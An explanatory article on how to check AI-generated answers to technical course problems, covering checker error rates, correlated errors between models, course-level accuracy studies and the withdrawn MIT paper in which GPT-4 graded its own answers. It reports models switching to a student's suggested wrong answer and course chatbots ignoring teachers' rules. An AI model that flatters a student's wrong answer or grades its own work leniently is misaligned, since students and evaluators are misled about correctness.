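# Checking the accuracy of AI answers to technical course problems

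## What it means to check an answer

A language model is an AI system that produces text, such as a worked solution, in reply to a written or pictured question. Students in mathematics, physics, engineering and programming courses use these models for homework, and some teachers use them for marking. Most of the answers are now right. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists removed the flawed questions from a sample of 100 undergraduate problems, and three leading models each answered 88 to 92 percent of the remaining 82 correctly. Roughly one answer in ten was still wrong, and a wrong solution can look as tidy as a right one.

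Checking an answer means deciding whether to accept it. The checker, which makes this decision, can be a program, another model or a person. How reliable an acceptance is depends first on what the checker can compare the answer with, and this varies with the kind of problem.

### Four kinds of problem

Many course problems end in a number or a formula. The checker compares this final answer with another one by matching text, allowing a numerical tolerance, or using algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes these methods in a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers. These methods all ignore the working, so a correct number reached through two mistakes that cancel out will pass.

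The answer to a programming exercise is a program, so a checker can run it on inputs whose correct outputs are already known and compare the results. These tests don't show whether the program works on other inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that models' measured success rates dropped by as much as 19 to 29 percent when researchers expanded the tests 80-fold in HumanEval, a standard collection of short programming problems.

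A proof usually ends with the statement given in the exercise, so comparing last lines doesn't show whether the proof is correct. The checker has to judge whether each step follows from the earlier ones. A person does this by reading the proof. A proof assistant such as Lean does it automatically. The proof is written in a formal language, and a small program accepts it only if every step follows. This works only if someone has first translated the exercise into Lean correctly.

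Explanations and diagrams have no single right form. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, Durham University, 2026) reports that five experienced markers graded the same physics essays and barely agreed on which were better. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so a checker has no stable standard to match for essays. On short structured questions with an answer key, three markers gave identical marks 77 percent of the time. Diagrams were more like the structured questions. When language models marked 1,400 plots, their ordering followed the human one closely (correlation above 0.83), probably because axes, units and labels give any marker something definite to look at.

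### With a reference answer and without one

A reference answer is the answer or worked solution that a course or dataset treats as correct. It lets the checker compare answers instead of solving the problem. Yeadon and colleagues had five models mark 1,151 answers that an older model, GPT-3.5, had written to school and textbook physics questions. The models marked first with no solution, then with the official one, then with a deliberately false one that had an error such as a flipped sign or a number ten times too large. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the average marking error was 0.131 of the available marks with no solution and 0.083 with the official one. It rose to 0.381 with the false solution, which the model largely followed despite the errors.

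Some reference answers are wrong by mistake. SciBench, a dataset of university textbook problems, contains an exercise with P(A) = 0.8, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A ∪ B) = 0.9, and gives the probability of both events together as 0.9. This is impossible, because two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) points out that the right value is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4. Ansari and colleagues traced 308 reported model errors on six physics benchmarks to their causes. In 194 cases the question or its reference answer was defective, in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in 19 the model was wrong. Because the sample included only suspected failures, these counts do not give an error rate for reference answers in general.

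A student working on a problem set usually has no reference to check an answer against, which is often why they ask a model. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) analyses how well a second model can check the answer in that position. The second model can only compare the answer with its own attempt at the problem, so its ability to solve limits its ability to grade. Suppose it solves the problem correctly with probability c, its mistakes are unrelated to those in the answer, and two wrong answers almost never match. Then the chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is (1 + c)/2. A checker that can solve 60 percent of the problems gets the order right 80 percent of the time, and one that can solve none gets it right 50 percent of the time. These figures are lower if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote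 the answer.

This limit holds where the only way to judge an answer is to redo the problem. Chen and colleagues exempt problems that allow a cheap local test, and physics has plenty of those. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, lists the ones a student can run without an answer key:

- check the units and the order of magnitude;
- try the method first on a case with a known answer;
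- substitute the result back, or differentiate the integral;
- take a limiting case, for instance switching off air resistance to see whether the parabola returns;
- solve the problem again by a different method.

Engelhardt, who teaches physics, concedes that such checks reduce the chance of undetected errors but don't eliminate it. They also help more in some subjects than in others. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine datasets and found that checking helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles. On specialist science questions, verifying an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

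### How far to trust an accepted answer

A checker can reject a correct answer (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance). For example, a text-matching program falsely rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is written as 1/2. Gupta and Joshi describe a program that falsely accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

False rejections can be hard to spot in real coursework. Ansari and colleagues found that an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) on a rope-tension problem because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

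Checkers differ in whether they more often reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones.

Together with the accuracy of the model that wrote the answer, these two rates fix how far to trust an acceptance. Let a be the model's accuracy, r the false rejection rate and f the false acceptance rate. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an answer is correct, given that the checker accepted it:

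P(correct | accepted) = a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f]

Suppose 80% of the answers are correct (a = 0.80), and the checker rejects 5% of correct answers (r = 0.05) and accepts 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.20). Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are correct, and the checker accepts 760 of them. It also accepts 40 of the 200 wrong answers. Of the 800 answers it accepts, 760 are correct, so the probability that an accepted answer is correct is 0.95.

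If f = 1 and the other values stay the same, the checker shares all the model's errors, so it passes all 200 wrong answers along with 760 correct ones. The fraction of passed answers that are correct is then 760/960, or about 0.79. This is slightly worse for the student than no check, because the checker rejects 40 correct answers and no wrong ones.

Lu and colleagues define the verifier gain as the trust after checking minus the model's plain accuracy. It is 0.15 in the first example and about −0.01 in the second. The gain is positive exactly when f is smaller than 1 − r, that is, when wrong answers pass the check less often than right ones.

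The false acceptance rate, f, has the largest effect on how reliable accepted answers are. The rule-based checker's f was zero on MATH-500, and at that rate every accepted answer is correct, however weak the model that produced it. With the language model checker's rates, an accepted answer is correct with probability 0.91 if a is 0.80, but only 0.71 if a is 0.50.

*FormaFin* (2026) gives a real example from finance. Its system turns the clauses of financial covenants into formulas and accepts a model's answer only if it matches the formula's result. One weak model answered only 24.1 percent of the questions correctly, but 99.0 percent of its accepted answers were correct. If the false rejection rate was near 5 percent, about the overall rate *FormaFin* reports, the equation above gives an f of roughly 0.3 percent. But the checker also rejected about three quarters of the weak model's answers.

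### Independent checks

The value of f depends on the combination of checker and model, because a checker may be excellent at catching errors in general but poor at catching the ones this model tends to make. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, therefore insists on measuring f on the model's own wrong answers. Han cites a 2025 measurement by Tsui in which 14 models let through an average of 64.5 percent of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from outside. A check is independent if its mistakes do not tend to coincide with the answer's mistakes, as when someone measures a current on the bench after a model has calculated it.

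Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the overlap out for two models that judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one judge accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and another accepts 5 percent, both will accept the same wrong answer 0.5 percent of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. If the first judge also accepts every wrong answer that the second accepts, the figure is 5 percent.

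The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to ask a model from another company. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of other model families. Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they ran 15 models on fixed true-or-false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Under a second way of reading the models' internal states, that rate rose slightly. Part of the gap between the studies may come from the task. Lu's checkers read a full worked solution, which could persuade a checker that reasons the same way, while Gorbett's models never saw each other's text.

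Different models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. This overlap was greater among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

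Repeating a check does not catch errors of a type the checker always misses. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct (a = 0.80), a quarter of its wrong answers are of a type the checker cannot catch, and the checker never rejects a correct answer. By Han's formula, the probability that an accepted answer is correct is then at most 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25), or 0.94, however many times the check is repeated. Han advises changing the type of check, for instance by using a tool or another source of evidence.

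### Completeness

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, describes an answer as correct if every value it proposes has the required property, and complete if it includes every value with that property. The answer x = 2 to the equation x² = 4 passes substitution but is incomplete, since x = −2 also works. Substitution tests only the proposed values, so it cannot establish completeness.

The same gap appears outside algebra. Ansari and colleagues describe a condensed matter physics problem where a model accepted, in all four attempts, the claim that a system is superconducting. The claim is false in the limit where electrons cannot hop between sites, which the question explicitly allowed.

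### Where the standard of correctness comes from

This suggests asking where any checker's standard of correctness comes from. Yin bases a six-level classification on this question.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own declaration | Nothing | The model adds "I checked it" |
| L1 | Fixed rules from the problem text | The answer fits the rules | The answer has the requested format |
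| L2 | An objective source independent of the model | The proposed answer is correct | Substituting a root into the equation |
| L3 | A property in a form that software can decide | Nothing is missing, for that property | Comparing the claimed solutions with the full solution set |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing, within the domain | The memory-safety check in the Rust programming language |
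| L5 | A universal checker | Everything | Impossible |

For a student, the most important distinction is between L0 and L2. A second language model is external to the first, but Yin does not count it as independent, because its errors have the same kind of origin. Yin therefore places its verdict at L0, the same level as the first model's assurance that it has checked its own work. In the trust formula, nothing at L0 keeps f away from 1. This grade is harsher than the measurements of Lu and colleagues would suggest, since they found gains from a second model. But Yin grades checks by what they guarantee, and a check without a guarantee can still catch errors.

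The classification is one author's proposal, which Yin tried out on algebra problems with the software SymPy, among other cases. The levels do not measure reliability, and Yin notes that an L2 check can be more accurate than an L3 check on the same problems. Placing a checker on the scale also takes judgement. Language models that applied the rules without seeing Yin's answers agreed fairly well with one another (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 to 0.84) but only moderately with Yin (0.43 to 0.55). Yin has not yet tested the scale with independent human raters.

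## Whole engineering courses answered without checking

A student who hands in a model's answers without reading them is right as often as the model is. Accuracy varies with the course, the form of the question and the age of the model.

### ChatGPT in a control course

In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) tested ChatGPT on a full semester of AE 353, a third-year course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The course covers control systems, such as the feedback mechanisms that keep an aircraft on its intended path. In fall 2024, the coursework consisted of about 115 pieces of work, including homework questions, two midterm exams, three programming projects and a final exam.

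The researchers imitated a student who wants to spend as little effort as possible. They used the free version of ChatGPT, which they identify as GPT-4. They gave it the questions as screenshots or plain text, or gave it the lecture notes on the same topic first. They submitted its first complete answer uncorrected. The online platform PrairieLearn automatically marked the homework and part of the final exam. The midterms and the rest of the final required written steps, with partial credit. Each project required Python code and a technical report.

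| Part of the course | ChatGPT (%) | Class average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38 | 91.44 |
| Exams | 89.72 | 84.81 |
| Projects | 64.34 | 80.99 |
| Whole course | 82.24 | 84.99 |

Both totals correspond to a B. ChatGPT's figures are its best, from the runs with lecture notes, and they involved some checking. PrairieLearn immediately marks homework answers right or wrong, and the researchers used this feedback to refine ChatGPT's next attempt. On numerical homework problems, ChatGPT scored 82.4 percent from a screenshot on the first attempt, and 89.3 percent with notes and further attempts. Scores were higher on questions about a single concept than on questions that combined several.

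The corrections did little to improve later work. *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost*, the university's account of the study, reports that a homework score of 90 percent was 90 or 92 percent by the end of the semester.

The projects lowered the grade. ChatGPT's code performed the basic functions but was weak at handling errors and making the parts of a system work together. The reports described methods better than they justified design choices. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also found very precise but unsupported numbers, heavy jargon, and concepts from beyond the course. Invented numbers like these are hard to spot because the extra decimal places make them look calculated. Project marks also reflect the quality of the design and the argument, so a mark of 64 percent does not mean that a third of the content was false.

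### Six newer models on 24 assignments

*Low Effort, High Grades?* (Chen, Eggl and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that again involved Ornik, tested more models on less coursework. It sampled 24 assignments from three undergraduate courses: introductory programming, numerical methods and computational algorithms. An automatic grader marked four multiple-choice questions and four programming tasks. Two graduate students used a rubric to mark four long answers on algorithm design. Course teaching assistants marked the other 12, which were short conceptual answers on numerical methods. The researchers had mixed these in with students' work without saying who wrote them.

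GPT-5-Thinking scored highest, at 98.47 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed at 97.08, DeepSeek-V3.1 at 96.94, GPT-5-Instant at 95.65, Claude Sonnet 4 at 94.61 and GPT-4o at 93.08. All six got full marks on the programming tasks. For every model, the short conceptual answers were less reliable than the long algorithm designs. Scores on the short answers ranged from 86.94 percent (Claude Sonnet 4) to 96.67 percent (GPT-5-Thinking), and the errors included wrong mathematical reasoning, methods the course had not taught, and explanations that were incomplete or contradicted themselves.

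The rise from 82 to 98 percent partly reflects a difference in the coursework tested. The sample contained no projects, which accounted for most of the marks ChatGPT lost in the control course. Even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 93 percent on the sample. The best of the six models is now more than a year old.

### How often current models are wrong

The more recent *CircuitReason-1k* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 circuit problems with diagrams from university textbooks and problem collections. An answer counted as correct only if every requested quantity was right, including its unit and sign. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 84.8 percent, and two models with openly available weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.6, came within a percentage point of that score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 64.4 percent.

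All nine models in the test did worse on problems with a long chain of results that depend on one another than on problems that needed a routine series of steps. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.1 percent of the routine problems but only 80.1 percent of those with long chains.

GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong on 152 problems, but some of those answers may have been right. An answer counted as wrong whenever the model graders could not reach a verdict, and textbooks contain mistakes, as did the physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues examined.

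Problems posed entirely in text are now much easier for models. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) had people mark models' answers to 18 university physics questions. Three models from late 2025 earned between 96.6 and 100 percent of the marks in every subject. In programming, *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments* (2026) describes 50 separate sessions on each of three quantum computing assignments. All 150 programs passed the automatic grader, even though the course staff had personalized the data and hidden the reference answers.

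The newest models have been tested on simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent on a stricter score, which counted a question only if the model answered it and three close variants correctly four times each.

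This second figure is higher than it would be if errors were independent. With a 3 percent risk of error on each answer, all 16 would then be right only about 61 percent of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, and a student who asks one of those questions again will often get another wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues did not use course problems, and they chose tasks that earlier models had sometimes failed, so answers to ordinary questions of the same difficulty should be right more often.

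### Misread diagrams

In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. AI models show the same weakness on course problems. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (Bralin and Rebello, 2026) tested o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, on the end-of-chapter problems from Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*. It solved 96 percent of the text-only problems and 79 percent of those with images. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered about 80 percent of 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering. Some models did poorly in electrical engineering because of the number of questions with figures rather than the subject itself.

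Models from 2024 misread a circuit in one of Donaldson and colleagues' physics questions. They placed resistors on the wrong parallel branches or invented junctions, so all their later calculations were for a different circuit. Most of these models earned less than a sixth of the marks. When the researchers tested a visual version of the problem in late 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro solved it perfectly, while GPT-5.1 still made small mistakes in the layout.

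In *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*, Culleton and Chang (2026) asked ChatGPT-5 to write 25 problems in statics, the study of forces on bodies at rest. It solved all 25 as text. When they redrew the same problems as diagrams, it solved 17, and with new numbers in the diagrams it solved 15. They conclude that the model recognized the images well enough but lost track of the information over several steps. The test is too small to settle this. On the ten multi-step problems, for instance, ChatGPT-5 solved two more after the numbers changed.

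### Wrong signs and directions

A model can get the size of a quantity right and its direction wrong. Donaldson and colleagues asked models to calculate a magnetic flux and then give the direction of an induced current. Almost every model released up to January 2025 scored 90.9 percent on this question, because each did the calculation correctly and then gave the wrong direction. The late-2025 models got the direction right only sometimes. Reversing the polarity of a source in a circuit is a similar error.

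In three-dimensional problems, Culleton and Chang saw ChatGPT put x components in the z direction and y components in the x direction. It did better when the problem stated the coordinates as vectors.

### Invented assumptions

When a model misses a detail in a problem, it may fill in what is usual in textbooks. One mechanics problem in the study by Donaldson and colleagues showed a horizontal force acting on a block on a slope. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated the force as parallel to the slope, which is the more common set-up. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro largely avoided this mistake.

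An AI answer can be wrong even when its algebra is correct. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) describes a fluid mechanics solution in which the model started from a wrong assumption, which led it to the wrong equation. It then integrated that equation consistently and got a wrong result. A reader who checked only the integration would miss the error.

### Answers to a different question

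Some wrong answers are correct values for a quantity the question didn't ask for. One problem from Yang and colleagues asked for the current through a branch shared by two loops, which was 3 A downward, but the model reported 1 A, an intermediate value from its solution. In another case, the model left out a factor of one half and gave a power of 25 W instead of 12.5 W. A third solution stopped before the last requested result.

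Models can also answer a more familiar problem in place of the one asked. Donaldson and colleagues found that early models applied the standard Lorentz transformation, which converts measurements between moving observers in special relativity, to a question that required the inverse. They suspect this happened because the standard form is far more common in physics texts.

### Problems that have no solution

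A good student will point out when the data in a problem are contradictory. There is less research on whether models do this than on their other errors. Kelly and colleagues started with failures that users had posted on social media and found five areas of failure, one of which was questions with a false premise. But only 12 of the 544 questions in their final test ask a model to recognize that something does not exist or did not happen.

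Ansari and colleagues describe a physics problem on superconductivity in which the model accepted a false claim every time. A student who repeated the question would have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

### Agreement with a student's wrong answer

Students often ask a model to confirm an answer they already have. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured how much a student's suggestion changes the reply. The experiment used 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a 57-subject test set, and five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again after a short remark such as "Is it C?" or a statement that the student was hesitating between two options. The suggested options were right in some versions and wrong in others.

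The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, answered 68 percent of questions correctly without a hint. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points, to about 83 percent, when the student mentioned the correct answer, and fell by up to 15 points, to about 53 percent, when the student mentioned only wrong ones.

Arvin's first example shows how much a student's hint can change a model's answer. With no hint, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct option, B, a probability of 63.7 percent. When the student asked about C, the probability of C rose from 20.7 to 98.9 percent. When the student wavered between A and D, both wrong, the probability of D rose to 99.9 percent.

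Larger models shifted less. GPT-4.1-nano switched to an option the student had mentioned in 18.8 percent of cases, compared with 6.2 percent for GPT-4.1 and 4.4 percent for GPT-4o. Greater ability does not fully explain the difference, since GPT-4.1 switched more often than GPT-4o despite being newer and generally more capable. The 15-point figure can't be assumed to apply to current models, because all five models tested are now old and Arvin told them to reply with a single letter, which left them no room to work the problem out first.

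A student who asks "Is it C?" is using the model to check an answer, and in this experiment, suggesting a wrong answer made the model more likely to accept it. It is safer to ask for a fresh solution without revealing one's own answer, and then compare the two.

### Wrong content as one failure among several

These errors all concern whether an answer is correct, but a teacher who sets up a chatbot for a course usually wants more than correct answers, such as for it to ask what the student has tried before explaining anything. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,726 real conversations with 217 chatbots that teachers in higher education had configured, and the instructions those teachers had written. Its failure rates come from the 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 of the chatbots. Most of the remaining conversations were teachers testing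 their own chatbots.

The researchers defined 29 kinds of failure. Two researchers labeled 45 conversations by hand, and GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the rest. Its labels agreed well with the human ones on those 45 (kappa 0.85).

| Failure | Share of the 900 conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step the teacher required | 53.8 |
| Did not explain at the start what it could do | 33.4 |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1 |
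| Asked several questions at once | 21.1 |
| Did something the teacher had forbidden | 16.6 |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1 |
| Revealed the full solution too early | 8.6 |

Skipped steps were more than five times as common as incorrect content. A check of the final answer would miss most of these failures and could even reward some. If the teacher asks for hints and the chatbot gives a complete, correct solution, an answer checker passes it even though the chatbot has done the student's work.

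The 10.1 percent is not an error rate for technical problems, because only four of the 35 chatbots were for science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and a conversation can contain many statements. The figure may also be too low, because a model can miss errors that it would have made itself. The kappa value does not show how well GPT-5.6 Sol detects false content, since it covers all 29 kinds of failure together.

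Liu and colleagues then wrote extra instructions to prevent the six most common failures and tested them on ten of the chatbots, with 200 college students acting as the intended users. Incorrect content fell from 10.3 to 2.1 percent of conversations. Skipped steps fell by a much smaller proportion, from 43.9 to 32.2 percent, and the share of conversations in which the chatbot gave away the solution too early rose from 6.0 to 9.8 percent.

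## The MIT curriculum study: a model grading its own answers

In June 2023, 15 researchers, several of them professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how much of the university's coursework a language model could do. They collected 4,550 questions with solutions from 30 courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science, and reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, solved every question in a test set of 288. GPT-4 had also graded the answers. Three MIT students published a critique within days, and Iddo Drori, one of the researchers, withdrew the paper on 24 June, nine days after posting it.

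### The procedure

The researchers drew the 288 questions at random from those that had a written solution and no image. GPT-4 first answered each one zero-shot, from the question alone, without worked examples. In a separate request, the researchers then gave GPT-4 the question, the reference solution and its answer, and asked it for a grade from 0 to 5.

Questions with a perfect grade were finished. The others went through up to four more methods, and GPT-4 graded the new answer each time:

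1. Few-shot: a program found the three most similar questions in the dataset and put them into the prompt, with their solutions, as examples.
2. Chain of thought: the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.
3. Self-critique: GPT-4 looked for problems in its last answer and wrote a new one.
4. Experts: GPT-4 tried again in the role of experts suited to the question.

| Methods used so far | Reported solve rate |
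|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.90 |
| + few-shot | 0.93 |
| + chain of thought | 0.95 |
| + self-critique | 0.97 |
| + experts | 1 |

At least some of the solve rates that Zhang and colleagues report seem to be average marks that include partial credit, so 0.90 may not mean nine questions in ten. For one course with 19 question parts, they give a rate of 0.83, which no whole number of solved parts out of 19 would produce.

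The program for the last step allowed GPT-4 as many as 15 graded attempts at one question. It used three experts per question, and in each role GPT-4 made up to three attempts and, if none passed, up to two more after self-critique. Each request started a new conversation, so the grader had no record of the answers it had already rejected. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reprinted the code in its report on the critique, *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023).

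The code also reversed the two inputs to the zero-shot function, which expected the expert's role first and the question second. GPT-4 therefore received the problem as its role and the name of an expert as the question to answer.

### The reference solution as a stop signal

The grader had access to the reference solution, which GPT-4 was not supposed to have while answering, and the grade decided whether GPT-4 tried again. In a comment reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI 17 The Litany*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg pointed out that this leaks the human solutions into the solving process. One of the self-critique prompts described the previous answer as "incorrect", which the program could determine only by comparing it with the solution.

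Raunak Chowdhuri, one of the three students, compared the procedure to someone with the answer sheet telling a student whether each attempt is right until one is. The comparison best fits multiple-choice questions, which made up 16 percent of the test set. If a question has four options, the model guesses at random each time, and the grader makes no mistakes, the chance that at least one of 15 guesses is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or about 0.99. The accepted answer is correct, but the model has shown no knowledge of the subject. A student without an answer key would not know which of the 15 guesses to hand in.

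### Retrying until a wrong answer passes

With an imperfect grader, retrying also lets wrong answers through. Suppose a model cannot solve a certain problem, and each of its wrong answers passes with probability f, the false acceptance rate. One attempt fails with probability 1 − f, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The probability that the grader eventually accepts a wrong answer is therefore

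1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| False acceptance rate f | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.995 |

A grader that accepts one wrong answer in ten (f = 0.1) will pass about two thirds of the unsolved problems if the model gets ten attempts at each. Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 problems on the first attempt and can never solve the other 200, and the grader accepts all correct answers. With one attempt, the grader also accepts 20 wrong answers, so the reported solve rate is 82 percent. With ten attempts, it accepts about 130 wrong answers, and the reported rate rises to 93 percent although the model solves no more problems than before. The share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 98 to 86 percent.

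The attempts are rarely independent. A model often repeats its mistake, and a grader that has rejected the mistake once will usually reject it again. In the extreme case, each unsolved problem gets the same wrong answer and the same verdict every time, so retrying adds nothing to the original 10 percent. The MIT procedure was probably some way from that extreme, because its changes of prompt and role were meant to get different answers from GPT-4.

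### Unsolvable questions

The students who wrote the critique, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, were close to finishing MIT's electrical engineering and computer science degree. They began reading the paper on the morning of 16 June and within two hours had concluded that the dataset was suspect, although its makers said they had reviewed it by hand.

The critics found at least ten questions that nobody could solve from the information given, and they put such cases at about 4 percent of the test set. One question asked for a comparison of two disks as a variation on "problem 2" but did not include problem 2. Another required an interactive terminal, which GPT-4 did not have. A third made a statement and asked nothing.

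The questions that lacked necessary data are a stronger reason to doubt the perfect score than any general concern about model graders. If GPT-4 scored perfectly on all 288 questions, the grader gave full marks to its answers to these too. Either the grader accepted answers it should have rejected, or GPT-4 guessed the reference answers or found them in the prompt.

### Solutions leaked through the examples

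The few-shot prompts were one source of leaked answers. Worked examples are fair as long as they differ enough from the question being asked, but the program chose the most similar questions it could find in a dataset with many near-copies. The test set alone contained 14 questions that were identical to others or differed by only a few characters.

The critics measured the overlap with a short script. It found the longest run of characters that a test question shared with one of its three examples, then divided the run's length by that of the shorter text. A value of 1 means one text contains the whole of the other. Many questions were nearly or completely identical to one of their examples.

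The script compares questions but not their solutions, so a problem with one changed number would also get a high value, even if its answer were different. However, Chowdhuri reported that some prompts contained full answers that GPT-4 could copy.

This leak cannot explain the initial 0.90, because the zero-shot prompts contained no examples. It affects the gains after that.

### A partial regrading by people

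To test the 0.90 figure, the students ran GPT-4 zero-shot on the questions again and had people grade the answers. Of the first 96 answers, about 58 percent were correct and 32 percent incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives an earlier count of 62.5 percent correct.

Chowdhuri and colleagues warned that the regrading was unfinished. They had shared the work with volunteers who had doctoral-level expertise, and they had not yet double-checked the grades. The 96 answers covered a third of the test set. Even if they were a random sample, the 58 percent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Mowshowitz added that poorer prompts can also make a rerun do worse.

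Still, the gap is too wide for sampling error alone. Even if every answer outside the 32 percent counts as correct, the total is 68 percent, far below 90. If 0.90 was the share of answers that GPT-4 passed, and it passed all the correct ones, then it also passed 22 of the 32 percent that were wrong, which gives an f of about 0.69. If 0.90 was an average mark, part of the gap comes from generous partial credit, and f cannot be worked out this way.

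Another exam from the same period gave a result close to the students' figure. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) reports that human markers, who knew they were grading a model, gave GPT-4 24 of 40 points, or 60 percent. This was a single exam, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The solve rates for the full MIT dataset also suggest a lenient grader. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 3,825 question parts zero-shot, with no retries. Its solve rate was 0.81 on multiple-choice questions, which leave a grader almost no room for judgement, but 0.91 on open questions, where grading depends heavily on judgement. The rate was 0.89 on parts whose solution was an image, although GPT-4 produced only text and could at best describe a picture or write code to draw one. The open questions may have been easier, but GPT-4 could also have got some multiple-choice answers right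 by guessing.

### The withdrawal

On 24 June, three of the paper's authors, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, published a statement that ended "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023) quotes them as saying that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors, and despite knowing of problems that needed correcting first.

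In an interview with the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, summarized in iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), Solar-Lezama also said that MIT instructors had not given permission to use their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had. The notice on the withdrawn paper mentions only the lack of permission to release the data and a model trained on it, not the grading.

The critics argued only that this paper had not shown that a language model could pass MIT's courses. Later models have come much closer, though their success does not make GPT-4's 2023 answers correct. In 2026, an MIT report found that AI can credibly complete most undergraduate assignments, according to Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments*.

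### What a different grader would have changed

If a teacher who made no marking errors had graded the answers instead of GPT-4, with everything else unchanged, most answers to the unsolvable questions would have failed, and so would the wrong answers that GPT-4 passed. The overall score would almost certainly not have been perfect.

Other faults would have remained. The teacher would have accepted a solution copied from a near-identical example, because it is correct. The model could also have kept guessing at multiple-choice questions until the teacher marked an answer correct. These faults come from the dataset and the retry procedure, and they inflate the model's measured ability even when every accepted answer is right.

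A separate fault is that GPT-4 graded its own answers, so the check was not independent. The MIT study cannot show how much this mattered, because no other model graded the same answers. The high false acceptance rate could equally come from GPT-4 grading all answers leniently, whoever wrote them.

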